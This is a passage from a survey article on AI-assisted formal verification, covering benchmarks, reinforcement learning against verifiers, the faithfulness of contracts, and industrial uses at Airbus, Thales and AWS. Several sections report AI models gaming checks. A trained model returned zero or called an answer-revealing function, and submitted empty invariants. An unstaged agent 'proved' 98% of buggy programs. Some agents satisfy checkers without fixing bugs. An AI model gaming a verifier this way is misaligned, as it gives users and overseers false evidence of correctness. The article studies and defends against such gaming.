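| AutoACSL | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | Program analysis and repair | 79% of the same 57 programs proved |
| Beg and colleagues | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | One attempt | 81% of obligations proved |
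| AutoACSL | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | Program analysis and repair | Over 88% of 604 programs proved |
| AutoACSL | Gemini 3 (November 2025) | Program analysis and repair | 96% of 604 programs proved |

The rows for AutoACSL suggest that both the method and the model matter. AutoACSL proved eight more programs than AutoSpec when both used the same older model, and it did better still with newer models, although on a different set of programs. But AutoACSL derives its postconditions from the code, so they can repeat the code's bugs.

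These tests also use mostly small programs. In a larger program, a precondition for one function may require stronger postconditions elsewhere, as happened with `list_length`. Preguss, whose annotations the students rated for readability, is designed for large programs. According to Zhou and colleagues, it uses potential run-time errors to guide the model and refines contracts across function calls.

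### Logic, training data or difficulty

Success rates have been much lower with VeriFast, another verifier for C, than with WP. Researchers tried ten models on 303 C functions, and VeriFast verified 31.4% of the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is no longer current, was the most successful model, and results were better when the prompt included a formal contract.

VeriFast is based on *separation logic*, in which a formula describes a particular part of memory. For example, a predicate `list(p)` can mean that `p` is null or points to a node followed by another list. Before the code reads `p->next`, an annotation has to "open" the predicate to expose the node, and usually another has to "close" it afterwards. Over 91% of the models' outputs preserved the intended behaviour, while 94% of the errors came from gaps in the models' knowledge of verifiers like this one. The models may have struggled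 with the annotations because separation logic requires more of them or because the models had seen few examples of the logic, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The vericoding benchmark allows a better comparison, because researchers translated many of the same tasks into all three languages. These are the shares that at least one model solved, for some of the benchmark's sources:

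| Source of tasks | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | 72% | 35% | 34% |
| APPS (programming problems) | 83% | 39% | 39% |
| HumanEval (short functions) | 93% | 26% | 8% |
| BigNum (large-integer arithmetic) | 48% | 5% | 13% |
| NumPy functions, as Hoare triples | 78% | 56% | 8% |

Verus relies on an SMT solver, as Dafny does, but its overall score is much closer to Lean's, so the difference between solvers and proof assistants does not by itself explain why Dafny came first and Lean last. Much of the gap between Verus and Lean comes from the NumPy tasks in the last row, which use a Lean feature that was new at the time. Without those tasks, the overall figures are about 40% for Verus and 33% for Lean.

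Bursuc and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between Dafny and Verus. Verus programs use fixed-size integers, so the model also has to prove that nothing overflows. Verus is newer than Dafny and has fewer public examples. The AI-made translations also didn't always convert correctly between Verus's mathematical and machine types, so some tasks may be hard because their contracts are poor. For Lean, they think the models' training was mostly on mathematics. They also point out that a person using Lean sees the proof state constantly, while the models were shown it only five times per task.

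Training data can't be the whole explanation, because there is very little Dafny to learn from either. Breen and colleagues found about 120,000 Dafny files on GitHub, compared with 400 million Python files. The low Lean scores also seem to reflect the limits of the 2025 models and their tools more than those of proof assistants, since agents later wrote millions of lines of Lean for the Signal proofs.

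Difficulty is easier to measure within one language. Faria and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results of 14 AI model configurations on their 110 programs. The best predictor of failure was the number of *proof helpers*, the extra assertions and lemmas that a solver needs beyond the contract and loop invariants. Each helper multiplied the odds of success by about 0.56, compared with 0.93 for each line of code. Two more helpers would lower a 90% chance of success (odds of 9 to 1) to about 74% (2.8 to 1). The two programs that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 never solved needed 4 and 10 lemmas in the experts' versions.

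Similarly, the practitioners Brugger and colleagues interviewed complained far more often about carrying out proofs than about finding invariants. A loop invariant describes what the program does, so a model can often work it out from the code. Whether a helper is needed depends on what the solver fails to prove, which is hard to predict without running it.

### Training against a live verifier

In all the results so far, the verifier checks a model's output but doesn't change the model. Developers can also base rewards on the verifier's response and use *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. Tan's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), shows what can go wrong. A program earned 1 point if Dafny proved it and 0.1 if it only compiled. On tasks held back from training,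 a small open model's average reward rose from 0.02 to 0.58.

Some of this improvement came from flaws in the tasks. One contract for a packing problem required only that the result not be negative, so the model returned zero. Another included a function that computed the answer, so the model called it. Tan then kept only the tasks whose contracts were faithful, weren't trivial and didn't reveal too much of the answer, which left 1,149 of the benchmark's 2,334 Dafny tasks. By the end of training on these tasks, the average reward was just under 0.10.

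A larger model, trained with up to four attempts per task, solved 31% of the held-out tasks. It hadn't really learned to repair proofs, since only 3 of 90 logged successes on held-out tasks came after a failed attempt. After one failure to prove an invariant, it submitted empty replacements.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, published in October, obtained much better results with a more detailed reward. If every attempt at a task fails, a reward for complete proofs gives the model nothing to learn from. They instead give credit for partial proofs. Obligations fall into categories such as postconditions, memory safety and termination, and the partial score is

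Ω = Σ w_c r_c / Σ w_c

Here r_c is the share of obligations in category c that the attempt meets, and w_c is the category's weight. When the model writes code as well as proof, postconditions have weight 1 and termination has weight 0.25. If a task has two postconditions and one termination obligation, an attempt that proves termination and one postcondition scores (1 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1) / 1.25 = 0.6.

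A complete proof earns 2 more points. A model loses 1 point and that bonus if it changes the contract, and loses 3 points if it assumes something instead of proving it, so an honest partial proof always scores higher than cheating. The researchers count a task's obligations before the model begins, so it can't earn credit by adding easy invariants of its own, such as "true".

The study used open models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. On DafnyBench programs held back from training, with both the code and the annotations removed, training raised the success rate from 66.1% to 93.5%. Rewarding only complete proofs gave 71.0%, and training the model to imitate reference proofs gave 53.2%, which is worse than no training. The best system also used a second model trained only to write proof hints. Without it, the rate was 88.7%.

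Ma and colleagues also trained on contracts derived from real problems in Python projects, with a median length of 117 lines, compared with 16 for DafnyBench. On tasks where the agent also had to fix the project's code, the share it solved, as judged by the projects' own tests, rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. The trained models also improved on Verus tasks, though their training included no Verus. This suggests that at least some of the skill transfers between languages, and that a shortage of examples in one language is less of an obstacle than it seems.

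### Verdicts without a guarantee

Most programmers use languages that have no mature verifier. In *Neuro-Formal Verification* (Lahiri, August 2026), an AI agent translates a Python program and the property it should satisfy into Dafny, then searches for a proof, which Dafny checks. Lahiri deliberately gives up any guarantee that the translation is faithful and aims for verdicts that are nearly always right.

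One example program adds 1 to every element of a list and computes the average, which should equal the original average plus 1. A buggy version adds 1 to the total instead of to each element. Since a failed proof isn't evidence of a bug, the agent has to prove that the property is false for a specific input. Dafny confirms this for the list [0, 0], where the buggy program returns 1/2 instead of 1.

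Lahiri tested the method on 103 correct Python programs and 103 buggy ones. Using Dafny, the method reached a verdict on 128 of them, and 92% of those verdicts were right, leaving about 10 wrong. A model that judged the programs without any proof gave a verdict on all 206, but only 72% were right, leaving about 58 wrong. A separate version used CBMC, which searches for errors in a limited number of passes through each loop. This version found counterexamples for 63% of the buggy programs, and 90% of its verdicts were right.

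The method depends on dividing the work into stages, so that the agent translates the program without aiming at a particular verdict and can't change the translation later to make the proof easier. When Lahiri let an agent use the verifier without these stages, it "proved" 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones. With the stages in place, most of the remaining errors came from preconditions that the agent inferred incorrectly.

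## Does a proved contract say what was meant?

The `max_of` contract has two `ensures` clauses. Suppose its author forgets the last one, which requires some element to equal the result. WP can then prove this function correct:

```c
int max_of(const int *a, int n) {
    return INT_MAX;
}
```

No `int` is larger than `INT_MAX`, so the remaining clause holds for every array. The function changes no memory and always returns. For the array {3, 7, 5} it returns 2,147,483,647. It is easier to prove than the correct version because it has no loop and needs no invariants. An AI model rewarded for successful proofs could easily end up writing such a function, as Tan's model did when it returned zero for the packing problem.

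A caller sometimes reveals that a contract is weaker than intended. The assertion in the earlier code that calling `max_of` on {3, 7, 5} returns 7 can no longer be proved, because the weaker contract allows any result of 7 or more. But someone has to write such a caller and try to prove something about it.

### A proved contract that allows the wrong answer

Missing clauses about memory are harder to notice. Zhou, Luo and Xu (2026), in *AutoFraming*, use this function (slightly shortened here), which adds the first two numbers in a buffer and stores the sum at `eaten`:

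```c
int parse_value(const uint16_t *buf, uint16_t len, uint16_t *eaten) {
    if (!buf || !eaten || len < 2)
        return -1;
    *eaten = buf[0];
    *eaten += buf[1];
    return 0;
}
```

A language model's first contract for the function guaranteed only that it returns 0 or −1, and WP proved that contract in full. Preguss, the system designed for large programs, produced a better contract. Its precondition requires both pointers to be valid, and its frame condition allows the function to change only `*eaten`. WP also proved this contract in full.

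Now suppose `buf` holds {3, 5} and a program calls `parse_value(buf, 2, &buf[1])`. The call meets the precondition, but `eaten` points to the second cell of the buffer:

1. The first assignment copies 3 into `buf[1]` and overwrites the 5.
2. The second assignment adds `*eaten` and `buf[1]`, which are now the same cell, and stores 3 + 3 = 6.

The intended answer was 8. A postcondition requiring `*eaten` to equal the sum of the two original values would have exposed the problem, because overlapping pointers can make it false. The contract by Zhou and colleagues excludes the call with a precondition and also gives a more detailed frame condition:

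```c
requires \separated(buf + (0 .. len-1), eaten);
assigns  *eaten \from buf[0 .. len-1], len;
```

The `\from` part means that the new value of `*eaten` may depend only on the buffer and its length. The precondition is somewhat stricter than necessary. It also forbids calls where `eaten` points to `buf[0]`, although the first assignment then changes nothing and the function still stores 8.

AutoFraming analyses the code for such overlaps instead of relying on a language model to notice them. It finds which memory each pointer reaches, which cells the function writes, and which inputs affect the values written. If two pointers could refer to the same kind of data, and an overlap could change a result visible to the caller, a fixed rule generates a `\separated` clause. Another rule generates the `\from` clauses. The model then adds whatever else the proof needs, such as loop invariants,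 and AutoFraming rejects any revision that removes or weakens the generated clauses.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on 84 functions from real C systems. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, AutoFraming produced frame conditions without errors for 78 functions, compared with 54 when it ran without the fixed rules and 28 for Preguss. These figures count every kind of frame error, so they don't measure how often `\separated` clauses are missing. For 51 of the 56 functions on which Preguss failed, Frama-C warned that the `assigns` clause was missing or incomplete. Yet WP had proved 94% of all the obligations from Preguss's contracts, so a high proof rate was little evidence that callers could rely on those contracts.

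### Soundness, completeness and vacuous preconditions

Richter and Wehrheim (2025), in *Beyond Postconditions*, give exact definitions of what can be wrong with a contract. Let f be the function its author intended, and V the set of inputs it should handle. A contract with precondition P and postcondition Q is *sound* if, for every input x:

P(x) ⇒ x ∈ V and Q(x, f(x))

In other words, the contract admits only valid inputs, and the intended result always satisfies the postcondition. The contract is *complete* if every program g that gives a wrong result for some valid input also violates the contract for some input:

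P(x) and not Q(x, g(x))

This is a different sense of "sound" from the one used for verifiers, where it means that the tool never accepts a false proof.

Four changes to the `max_of` contract show the possible faults:

| Change | Fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the last `ensures` clause | Incomplete | WP can prove a body that returns `INT_MAX` |
| Require every element to be *less* than the result | Unsound | The correct body fails |
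| Require both `n > 0` and `n < 0` | Vacuous precondition | WP can prove any body |
| Require `n == 1` | Precondition too strong | WP can prove a body that returns `a[0]` |

A *vacuous* precondition is one that no input satisfies. A contract with such a precondition is sound by the definition above, because no input could make it fail, but it is useless because it isn't complete.

WP's smoke tests check for contradictions like the one in the third row, but they can't detect the fault in the fourth, because an array of length one satisfies `n == 1`. A simple safeguard is to list a few inputs that the function must accept, such as {3, 7, 5}, and check that the precondition allows each one.

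### Contracts derived from the code they check

Another fault arises when a model writes the contract by reading the code. Consider again the faulty `max_of` that starts `m` at 0 and therefore returns 0 for {−5, −2}. A model could describe its behaviour accurately:

```c
ensures \result >= 0;
ensures \forall integer i; 0 <= i < n ==> a[i] <= \result;
ensures \result == 0 ||
        \exists integer i; 0 <= i < n && a[i] == \result;
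```

With suitable loop invariants, WP would prove that the faulty code meets this contract, and a corrected version would fail to meet it. The reasoning is circular, since the proof shows only that the code matches its own behavior.

In *Seeking Specifications*, Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2025) of Chalmers University of Technology studied whether a model can avoid this by inferring what the programmer intended. They inserted small bugs into 50 C programs, used DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025, to generate three ACSL contracts for each program, and read the model's reasoning. With the original function names, the model identified the bug in 110 of 150 runs. Replacing the names with meaningless ones made little difference.

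One program was meant to test whether a word is a palindrome, but it started its comparison one position past the last letter. The model recognised the mistake but specified the code as written, because the prompt had asked it to annotate that code. It made the same choice in every reasoning trace the researchers examined. When they changed the prompt to mention possible bugs and ask for the intended behaviour, the contracts came closer to what was meant.

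The group's earlier study, *Specify What?* (2024), found the opposite default, with GPT-4 more often following the intent it had inferred, even when the code contradicted it. Users should therefore state in the prompt which behaviour they want. Many of the programs were familiar, such as binary search, so a model could recognise their purpose. A model can't infer a company's refund policy from faulty code in the same way.

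### Giving the model the requirement as well

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave models an English description along with the code. The 500 correct and 903 incorrect C programs were all based on people's solutions to programming-contest problems, and the models weren't told which were correct. If a contract matches the description, its proof should succeed for a correct program and fail for an incorrect one.

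| Model | Correct programs proved (of 500) | Incorrect programs proved (of 903) | Share of proved programs that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 | 33 | 79% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 | 69 | 53% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 | 83 | 47% |

The last column depends on the other two and on the share of programs that were incorrect, which was nearly two thirds. Even so, when GPT-5.4-mini wrote the contract, a program with a successful proof was more likely to be incorrect than correct.

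Wang and colleagues classed the contracts behind these false successes as *weak* if they left out the clause that would have exposed the bug, and *misled* if they described the faulty behaviour. Misled contracts were more common for all three models and accounted for 27 of GPT-5.5's 33. Only about a quarter of the incorrect programs received a contract that the researchers' tests classified as matching the description. That may be an underestimate, because the tests couldn't classify many of GPT-5.5's more complex contracts. The researchers also turned off the models' extended reasoning.

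The description could even make proofs harder. One problem defined each pattern of cells from the previous one. Given the description and the code, GPT-5.5 wrote a contract that followed this definition, and WP couldn't complete the necessary induction. When GPT-5.5 had only the code, it copied the formula `2*n*(n-1)+1` into the postcondition, and WP proved it immediately. A benchmark that counts only successful proofs would score the copied formula higher, although both contracts are probably right.

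Repair can add to the problem. When Wang and colleagues let GPT-5.5 revise its contracts in response to WP's errors, the number of correct programs it proved rose from 110 to 166, but the number of incorrect programs with a faithful contract fell slightly, from 256 to 251. A failed proof can mean that the contract needs repair or that the code has a bug, and the model couldn't reliably distinguish the two. The other two models did improve on incorrect programs.

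The researchers also tried HoarePrompt, in which a model reasons in English about the program's state after each step, without proving anything. On a subset of 557 programs, HoarePrompt with GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5% of the correct programs and 6.4% of the incorrect ones. On the full collection, proofs of GPT-5.5's own contracts accepted 25% of the correct programs and 4% of the incorrect ones. The proofs therefore rejected a slightly larger share of the programs that didn't meet their English descriptions, but also a far larger share of those that did.

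### Testing the contract

SpecSyn looks for weak contracts by altering the program and checking whether the proof still succeeds on the altered version, called a *mutant*. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) describes a tool that creates mutants of Dafny programs using 32 kinds of change, such as replacing `+` with `-` or deleting a statement.

The example program returns the elements common to two arrays. Its postcondition requires every element of the result to be in both arrays. If the tool deletes the `if` block that adds elements, the program always returns an empty list, but Dafny still proves that it meets the postcondition. The postcondition should also require every common element to be in the result.

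Amaral and colleagues ran the tool on 794 programs and examined 284 surviving mutants by hand. They found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code inspected. Most surviving mutants were therefore not evidence of a weak contract. Some mutations do not change a program's behaviour. In `max_of`, for example, replacing `a[i] > m` with `a[i] >= m` only makes the program assign `m` a value it already holds.

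The method can also miss a weak contract. If `max_of` loses its last `ensures` clause but keeps the loop invariant that `m` is one of the elements, many mutants will still fail because of the invariant. But someone could later replace both the loop and its invariants with `return INT_MAX`, and the proof would succeed. A tool called IronSpec instead strengthens the contract and checks whether the original code still satisfies it. According to Amaral and colleagues, it found two faults in the specifications of 14 Dafny methods.

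Researchers can use mutants to score AI-written contracts too. Richter and Wehrheim gave models the description and first line of 164 Python functions but not the body, so the contracts couldn't copy bugs from the code. They then checked each contract against a correct implementation and a set of faulty ones. The results for GPT-5, from 2025, were:

- 89% of its contracts passed the tests with the correct implementation.
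- 81% were sound, in that a verifier searching for up to 60 seconds found no violation.
- Of the sound contracts, 30% were also complete enough to reject every faulty implementation.

Only about a quarter of the contracts were therefore both sound and complete by these measures. One of the tasks was to find the largest prime factor of a number. In earlier research, a model wrote a postcondition for this task that required the result to be a prime factor but didn't require it to be the largest. For 15, it would accept 3 as well as the correct answer, 5.

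Soundness also depended on whether the model had to write preconditions. When Richter and Wehrheim asked GPT-5 only for postconditions, 13% of the results were sound. Most of the others failed because they didn't exclude invalid inputs, so they would cause false alarms in a verifier.

Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, tested 24 models on 40 new tasks, and none wrote correct conditions for all of them. The models did better on preconditions than on postconditions. Automatically generated tests found errors in some answers that had passed the researchers' handwritten tests, so scores based on a few examples can be too high.

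Incomplete contracts can still find bugs. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that AI-written postconditions caught one in eight of the bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from large Java projects. This is useful for testing, but it falls far short of showing that a program is correct.

### Contracts for real bug reports

Task descriptions in contests and benchmarks are more precise than most bug reports. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) provides formal specifications for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in Python projects. In each task, an agent has to fix the code, and hidden tests check the fix.

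One task concerns a plotting library that cut off the top of some histograms. The specification requires the plot's bounding box to contain every point and each side of the box to touch at least one point. These are the two `ensures` clauses of `max_of`, applied to all four sides. Without the second condition, an oversized box would satisfy the specification.

Claude Opus 4.8, working without a specification, passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the 500 tasks. An AI auditor then tried to write new tests that the known correct fix passed and Claude's fix failed. After this audit, only 58.2% of the tasks still counted as solved. Ma and colleagues say the audit rejected a quarter of the passing fixes, but it rejected nearly a third of them, since the 26.8-point drop is a share of all 500 tasks and only 425 fixes had passed. The auditor used the known fix as the standard, so some of the differences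 could concern behaviour that the bug report didn't specify.

The researchers also varied who wrote the specification:

| What the agent had | Tasks that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| Only the bug report and the code | 85.0% |
| A verifier, with a specification it had to write itself | 83.8–85.6% |
| The location of the fix | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

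The ranges cover three verification systems, including Lean. A correct specification helped the agent considerably, and only part of the gain came from showing where to make the change. Having the agent write its own specification brought no clear benefit.

In a separate test, only 56% of the model's specifications passed an audit. The most common fault, found in 42.5% of cases, was leaving out part of the behaviour that the bug report required, often because the fix involved several functions and the model had specified only some of them. A verifier can't detect this, because each of the specified functions may have a good contract.

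### Auditing a successful proof

AI agents sometimes satisfy a checker without solving the task. If someone other than the agent wrote the contract, checking for this can be mostly mechanical. AxDafny, for example, searches for missing clauses and unproved assumptions. When training models with a verifier, Ma and colleagues required the submitted contract to match the original exactly, which also catches an added precondition that excludes difficult inputs.

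No such comparison is possible when the AI also writes the contract. For SWE-Proof, the researchers accepted a specification only after a longer series of checks, including these:

- The proof had to fail for the code as it was before the fix.
- It also had to fail for most versions of the fixed code with one operator changed.
- AI auditors looked for correct code that the specification rejected and incorrect code that it accepted.
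- Any fact assumed about an existing function had to hold when the researchers ran that function on generated inputs.
- The verified version of the fix had to agree with the real Python code on at least 100,000 generated inputs.

A team working on a new bug has no known fix to compare with, but it can still run the first two checks using its own proposed fix. The first check is especially easy to run because the faulty code already exists. If the proof succeeds for that code, the specification doesn't cover the bug.

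When agents wrote their own specifications, 92% failed the audit if the agent had not fixed the problem, compared with 51% if it had. But the auditors were AI models too, so they could share the agent's misunderstanding of the bug report.

### Reviewing the contract instead of the code

Advocates hope that reviewing a contract, a type or a theorem will be easier than reviewing the code. It probably is for sorting or compression, since a short statement can cover a long program. In the SLH-DSA case, a reviewer found a bug by asking why a precondition was there, which also supports this hope.

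But contracts aren't always short. The median specification in SWE-Proof is 117 lines, while the fixes average 14. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a specification describes the behaviour of whole functions and a fix only changes part of them. Still, a reviewer short of time would be tempted to read the fix instead of the specification.

Short contracts for only the outermost functions may not be enough either. In *Skeleton Coding* (2026), Golatkar, Achille and colleagues gave coding agents an outline of a program with a short contract for each function. This reduced errors on hidden tests by 48% compared with the best descriptions of the program's overall behaviour. A complete, proved contract for the whole program would make the inner contracts unnecessary for correctness, but few large programs have one.

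Granberry and colleagues argue that ACSL is so expressive that people can overlook mistakes in it as easily as in code. The experiments on reading contracts give this some support, since most participants failed to recognise the incorrect postcondition for `common`, and students rated incomplete ACSL annotations about as highly as complete ones.

English descriptions can hide errors too. *Better Specifications, Better Code* (Gidey, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-written contract in which each clause had a formal expression and an English description. The description correctly required a calculation over every contiguous part of a list, but the expression performed it only once. A reviewer who read only the English would have approved the contract, and the code generated from it was wrong.

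Concrete examples might make reviews more reliable. A reviewer who sees that the contract for `max_of` accepts 2,147,483,647 as the maximum of {3, 7, 5} doesn't need to know ACSL to spot the problem. None of these studies tested that idea, and none compared how many mistakes one group found in the code with how many another found in the contract.

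## What whole systems built with contracts have cost and delivered

Most of the evidence so far comes from single functions and benchmark programs. A few organisations have used contracts for whole products, including aircraft software, smart cards and the service that decides who may access data in Amazon's cloud. Almost all accounts of these projects come from people who built the systems or the tools, and the accounts describe successes. A team that gives up on a verifier has little reason to publish, so these cases are better evidence that such projects can succeed than of how often they do.

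### Proofs in place of unit tests at Airbus

Airliner software has to meet the DO-178 standard, which requires developers to verify each function against its detailed requirements. They usually do this with unit tests, which run one function on chosen inputs. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that a project may spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development.

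Airbus replaced some of these tests with *unit proofs*, in which a tool proves that a C function meets its contract. The first tool, Caveat, came from the French research agency CEA and was a predecessor of Frama-C's WP. Baudin, Pacalet and colleagues described an early experiment with it on avionics code in 1999. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, reports that Airbus has used it in production since 2002. Engineers wrote the contracts during detailed design, before anyone wrote the code. Airbus used unit proofs for parts of the critical software on the A380, A350 and A400M.

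Moy and Ledinot's article, which an Airbus engineer co-wrote, reports that unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, in particular because it made maintenance easier. People still had to check that each contract specified the right value for every output and look for code that could never run. They also analysed the compiler's output, because the proofs covered only the C source.

Moving from Caveat to WP took years. Caveat proved 96% of obligations automatically, and Airbus wanted WP to do better. Correnson (2017), in *From 80% to 99%*, a talk by one of WP's developers, puts WP's rate on the first Airbus code at under 50% in 2011. One function had 54 obligations, and 30 of them needed proofs in Coq. For another function, which had many `if` statements in a row, WP ran out of time before it had even generated the obligations. The developers then built the simplifier Qed and worked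 through the failures module by module:

| Year | Lowest automatic proof rate for any test module | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 35% | 100% |
| 2014 | 81% | 100% |
| 2016 | 90% | 100% |

Airbus designed its own contract language, DCSL. *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, 2018) describes a compiler that translates each DCSL contract either into ACSL for proof with WP or into a test that checks the function's results. If a proof is impractical, developers can test the function without rewriting its contract.

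One of their examples is a driver function that reports whether a data transfer has finished. Slightly simplified, it is:

```c
status = channel->SR;               // hardware status register
if (status & BUSY)  return E_BUSY;
if (status & ERROR) return E_ERROR;
return E_OK;
```

The contract has a case for each return value and requires the function to read the register exactly once, because the hardware can change the register at any moment. If the function read it twice, the transfer could still be busy at the first read and finished by the second. WP also checks that the cases are complete.

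The function has no loop, so it needs no invariant, and much of Airbus's code seems to be like this. Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues (2019), in *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering*, give these figures for the first two years of the new process:

- About 60 developers had written 3,315 C functions and 230 assembly routines.
- WP had proved 98.5% of the C functions. The developers tested the others, about 50, along with the assembly routines.
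- 336 C functions, or 10%, needed hand-written loop invariants.
- 75 functions, or 2.3%, needed a person to finish some of the proofs interactively.

These 60 developers are probably the best evidence that working engineers can use proved contracts, since the interview studies mostly covered researchers and experts. Each developer had 12 days of training and could ask specialists for help. Some still wrote the code before the contract, and they saw ACSL, which they needed for loop annotations, as yet another language to learn. Airbus made the process mandatory for all new avionics software it develops itself.

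It is less clear how much money this saved. Airbus aimed to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. In 2018 its engineers had no definite measurements but were confident of a 50% productivity gain. Correnson (2021), in *Les logiques de programmes à l’épreuve du réel*, attributes a figure of 30% to a later Airbus report. That is still substantial, but it may not account for the years CEA spent improving WP. The 2019 figures also don't count the bugs found, so they can't show whether proofs caught more mistakes than tests would have.

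Alongside proof, Airbus used Astrée, an abstract-interpretation tool that analyses the whole program, to check WP's assumptions about overflow and separate memory. It compiled the code with CompCert, so the proofs about the C source also applied to the machine code.

Dassault Aviation tried a similar combination on flight-control software for its Falcon business jets. According to Moy and Ledinot, Frama-C's abstract interpretation proved about 85% of a few hundred conditions, and WP proved the rest. Dassault couldn't calculate a saving, because engineers had previously justified these conditions by hand and never tested them.

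### Smart cards at the highest security level

Smart cards often run small programs from several suppliers, so the JavaCard virtual machine that runs these programs has to keep each one's data separate. Thales used Frama-C to verify its virtual machine, which has just over 7,000 lines of C. Frama-C (2021) reports that WP generated more than 52,000 proof obligations from the code's ACSL annotations, about seven per line of C, and that all of them were proved.

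*Proof of Security Properties*, a 2024 talk by Djoudi and Kosmatov of Thales, describes the use of MetAcsl, a Frama-C add-on that applies one general rule throughout a program. This meant people didn't have to write an annotation for each obligation. For example, if a rule forbids writing to another program's data, the add-on can insert an assertion at every write, and a reviewer reads the one rule instead of hundreds of assertions.

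Thales wanted these proofs partly for certification. The international Common Criteria scheme has seven assurance levels, and the top two require formal methods. ANSSI (2022), France's cybersecurity agency, certified a Thales JavaCard virtual machine at level 7, the highest. CEA-List's *Towards the formal certification of security products* credits add-ons to Frama-C, which CEA-List develops, with making this possible. According to sec-certs' *MultiApp V5.0 Java Card Virtual Machine*, the product was evaluated by CEA-Leti, which belongs to the same research agency as CEA-List, so the evaluator wasn't entirely separate from the tool's developer.

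Gemalto, a card maker that Thales later bought, had reached level 7 earlier with a proof assistant. Chetali (2008) reports more than 117,000 lines of Coq and 1,600 theorems for about 20,000 lines of C. The work began in 2002, and the evaluation, which included training the evaluator, ended in 2007. The Coq development modelled the virtual machine as five state machines, whereas Thales attached its annotations to the C code. The two projects may have proved different properties, so their sizes don't show which method took less work. Chetali found the informal parts of the work the most complex.

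### Replacing Amazon's authorization engine

Whenever a customer's program tries to read a file or start a server on Amazon Web Services (AWS), an authorization engine decides whether to allow it. The engine makes more than a billion decisions per second. By 2019 its developers found it hard to change the Java code without risking mistakes. In *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues describe spending four years replacing it with an engine written in Dafny.

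The developers first considered proving contracts for the existing Java code, but the available verifiers did not handle its exceptions and mutable data well. So they wrote a simple specification in Dafny, then a fast implementation, and proved that each method returns the same value as the corresponding specification function.

One such function decides whether a file name matches a pattern such as `photo-*.jpg`. At each star, the specification tries both ending the star's match there and extending it by one character. This is easy to understand but can take exponential time. The production version takes at most quadratic time and has 220 lines, 111 of which are ghost code.

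The whole project had these sizes:

| Part | Lines |
|---|---|
| Dafny specification and proofs | 11,570 |
| Dafny contracts for Java's libraries, assumed without proof | 1,557 |
| Dafny implementation | 2,751 |
| Java generated for production | 3,303 |

Chakarov and colleagues put the ratio of specification and proof to implementation at about 5 to 1, compared with 20 to 1 for the first version of seL4. A third of the effort went into specification, implementation and proof, a third into compilation, and a third into testing. The standard Dafny compiler produced slow Java that was hard to read, so the team wrote its own. This compiler has no correctness proof. The team checked it by running generated programs through both compilers and found several bugs in the new one.

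Most changes to the code or the tools also broke at least one proof, and repairing these brittle proofs delayed releases by up to 14 days. The team rewrote the worst proofs to depend less on the solver's search. In the string-processing module, this increased the proof code from 300 lines to 1,100, but it helped cut the number of brittle proof obligations in the project from 41 to 4. Dafny's creator, Leino, is one of the paper's 38 authors, so few other teams could expect the same expertise.

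#### Testing a specification against production traffic

The proofs couldn't show that the specification matched the old engine, whose behaviour customers relied on. So the team made the specification executable and ran it and the old engine on generated requests. Random requests were of little use because the engine would refuse nearly all of them immediately, so the developers wrote generators that produced matching policies and requests. These tests found 13 differences.

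In 2023 the new engine ran alongside the old one on real requests, with only the old engine's answers taking effect. The share of requests sent to both rose gradually from 0.1% to 100%. This revealed seven more differences, all caused by errors or gaps in the specification.

One difference between the old and new engines arose because the developers had dropped milliseconds from dates to simplify the proofs. If a policy allows access before 12:00:00.500 and a request arrives at 12:00:00.200, the old engine allows it. The new engine treats both times as 12:00:00, so it refuses the request because it no longer comes before the limit. Dafny could prove that the implementation matched the specification because both ignored milliseconds.

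The eighth version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests, about 12 days of traffic at a billion requests per second. AWS switched to the new engine in 2024, kept the old one running for another month as a check, and found no differences. The new engine was about three times as fast. Its developers could optimise it boldly because they had to prove that each optimisation left the results unchanged, and they never saw an optimisation cause a wrong answer.

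### Cedar's move to Lean

Cedar, a newer authorization language from AWS, also started with Dafny, but its developers later moved to Lean. They write an executable specification in Lean and prove its most important properties. They write the production engine separately in Rust, then run both on random inputs and compare the answers. Chakarov and colleagues think this gives weaker assurance than their own method, because nobody proves that the Rust code matches the specification.

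They don't explain why Cedar changed tools, but one possible reason is how its developers divide the work. Their proofs are about a mathematical specification with no loops or changing memory, so the developers have less need for Dafny's support for verifying efficient code. If they had stayed with Dafny, brittle solver proofs would still have been a problem.

### AI agents writing SPARK at secunet

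In July 2026 secunet, a German security company, reported an experiment in which AI agents wrote code, contracts and proofs together. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) describes using GPT-5.5 and then Claude Opus 4.8 to build cryptographic and network software in SPARK. A human supervisor suggested strategies and reviewed results but never wrote code, contracts or proof steps. Philipp switched models mainly to save money and noticed no change in quality.

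The agents received a standard or a description and had to pass four kinds of check:

1. **Proof.** GNATprove checked contracts and the absence of run-time errors for all inputs.
2. **Known-answer tests.** The program's output had to match published examples byte for byte.
3. **Interoperability tests.** The program had to communicate with independent software, such as OpenSSH.
4. **Timing checks.** Two tools looked for signs that a program's running time depended on secret data.

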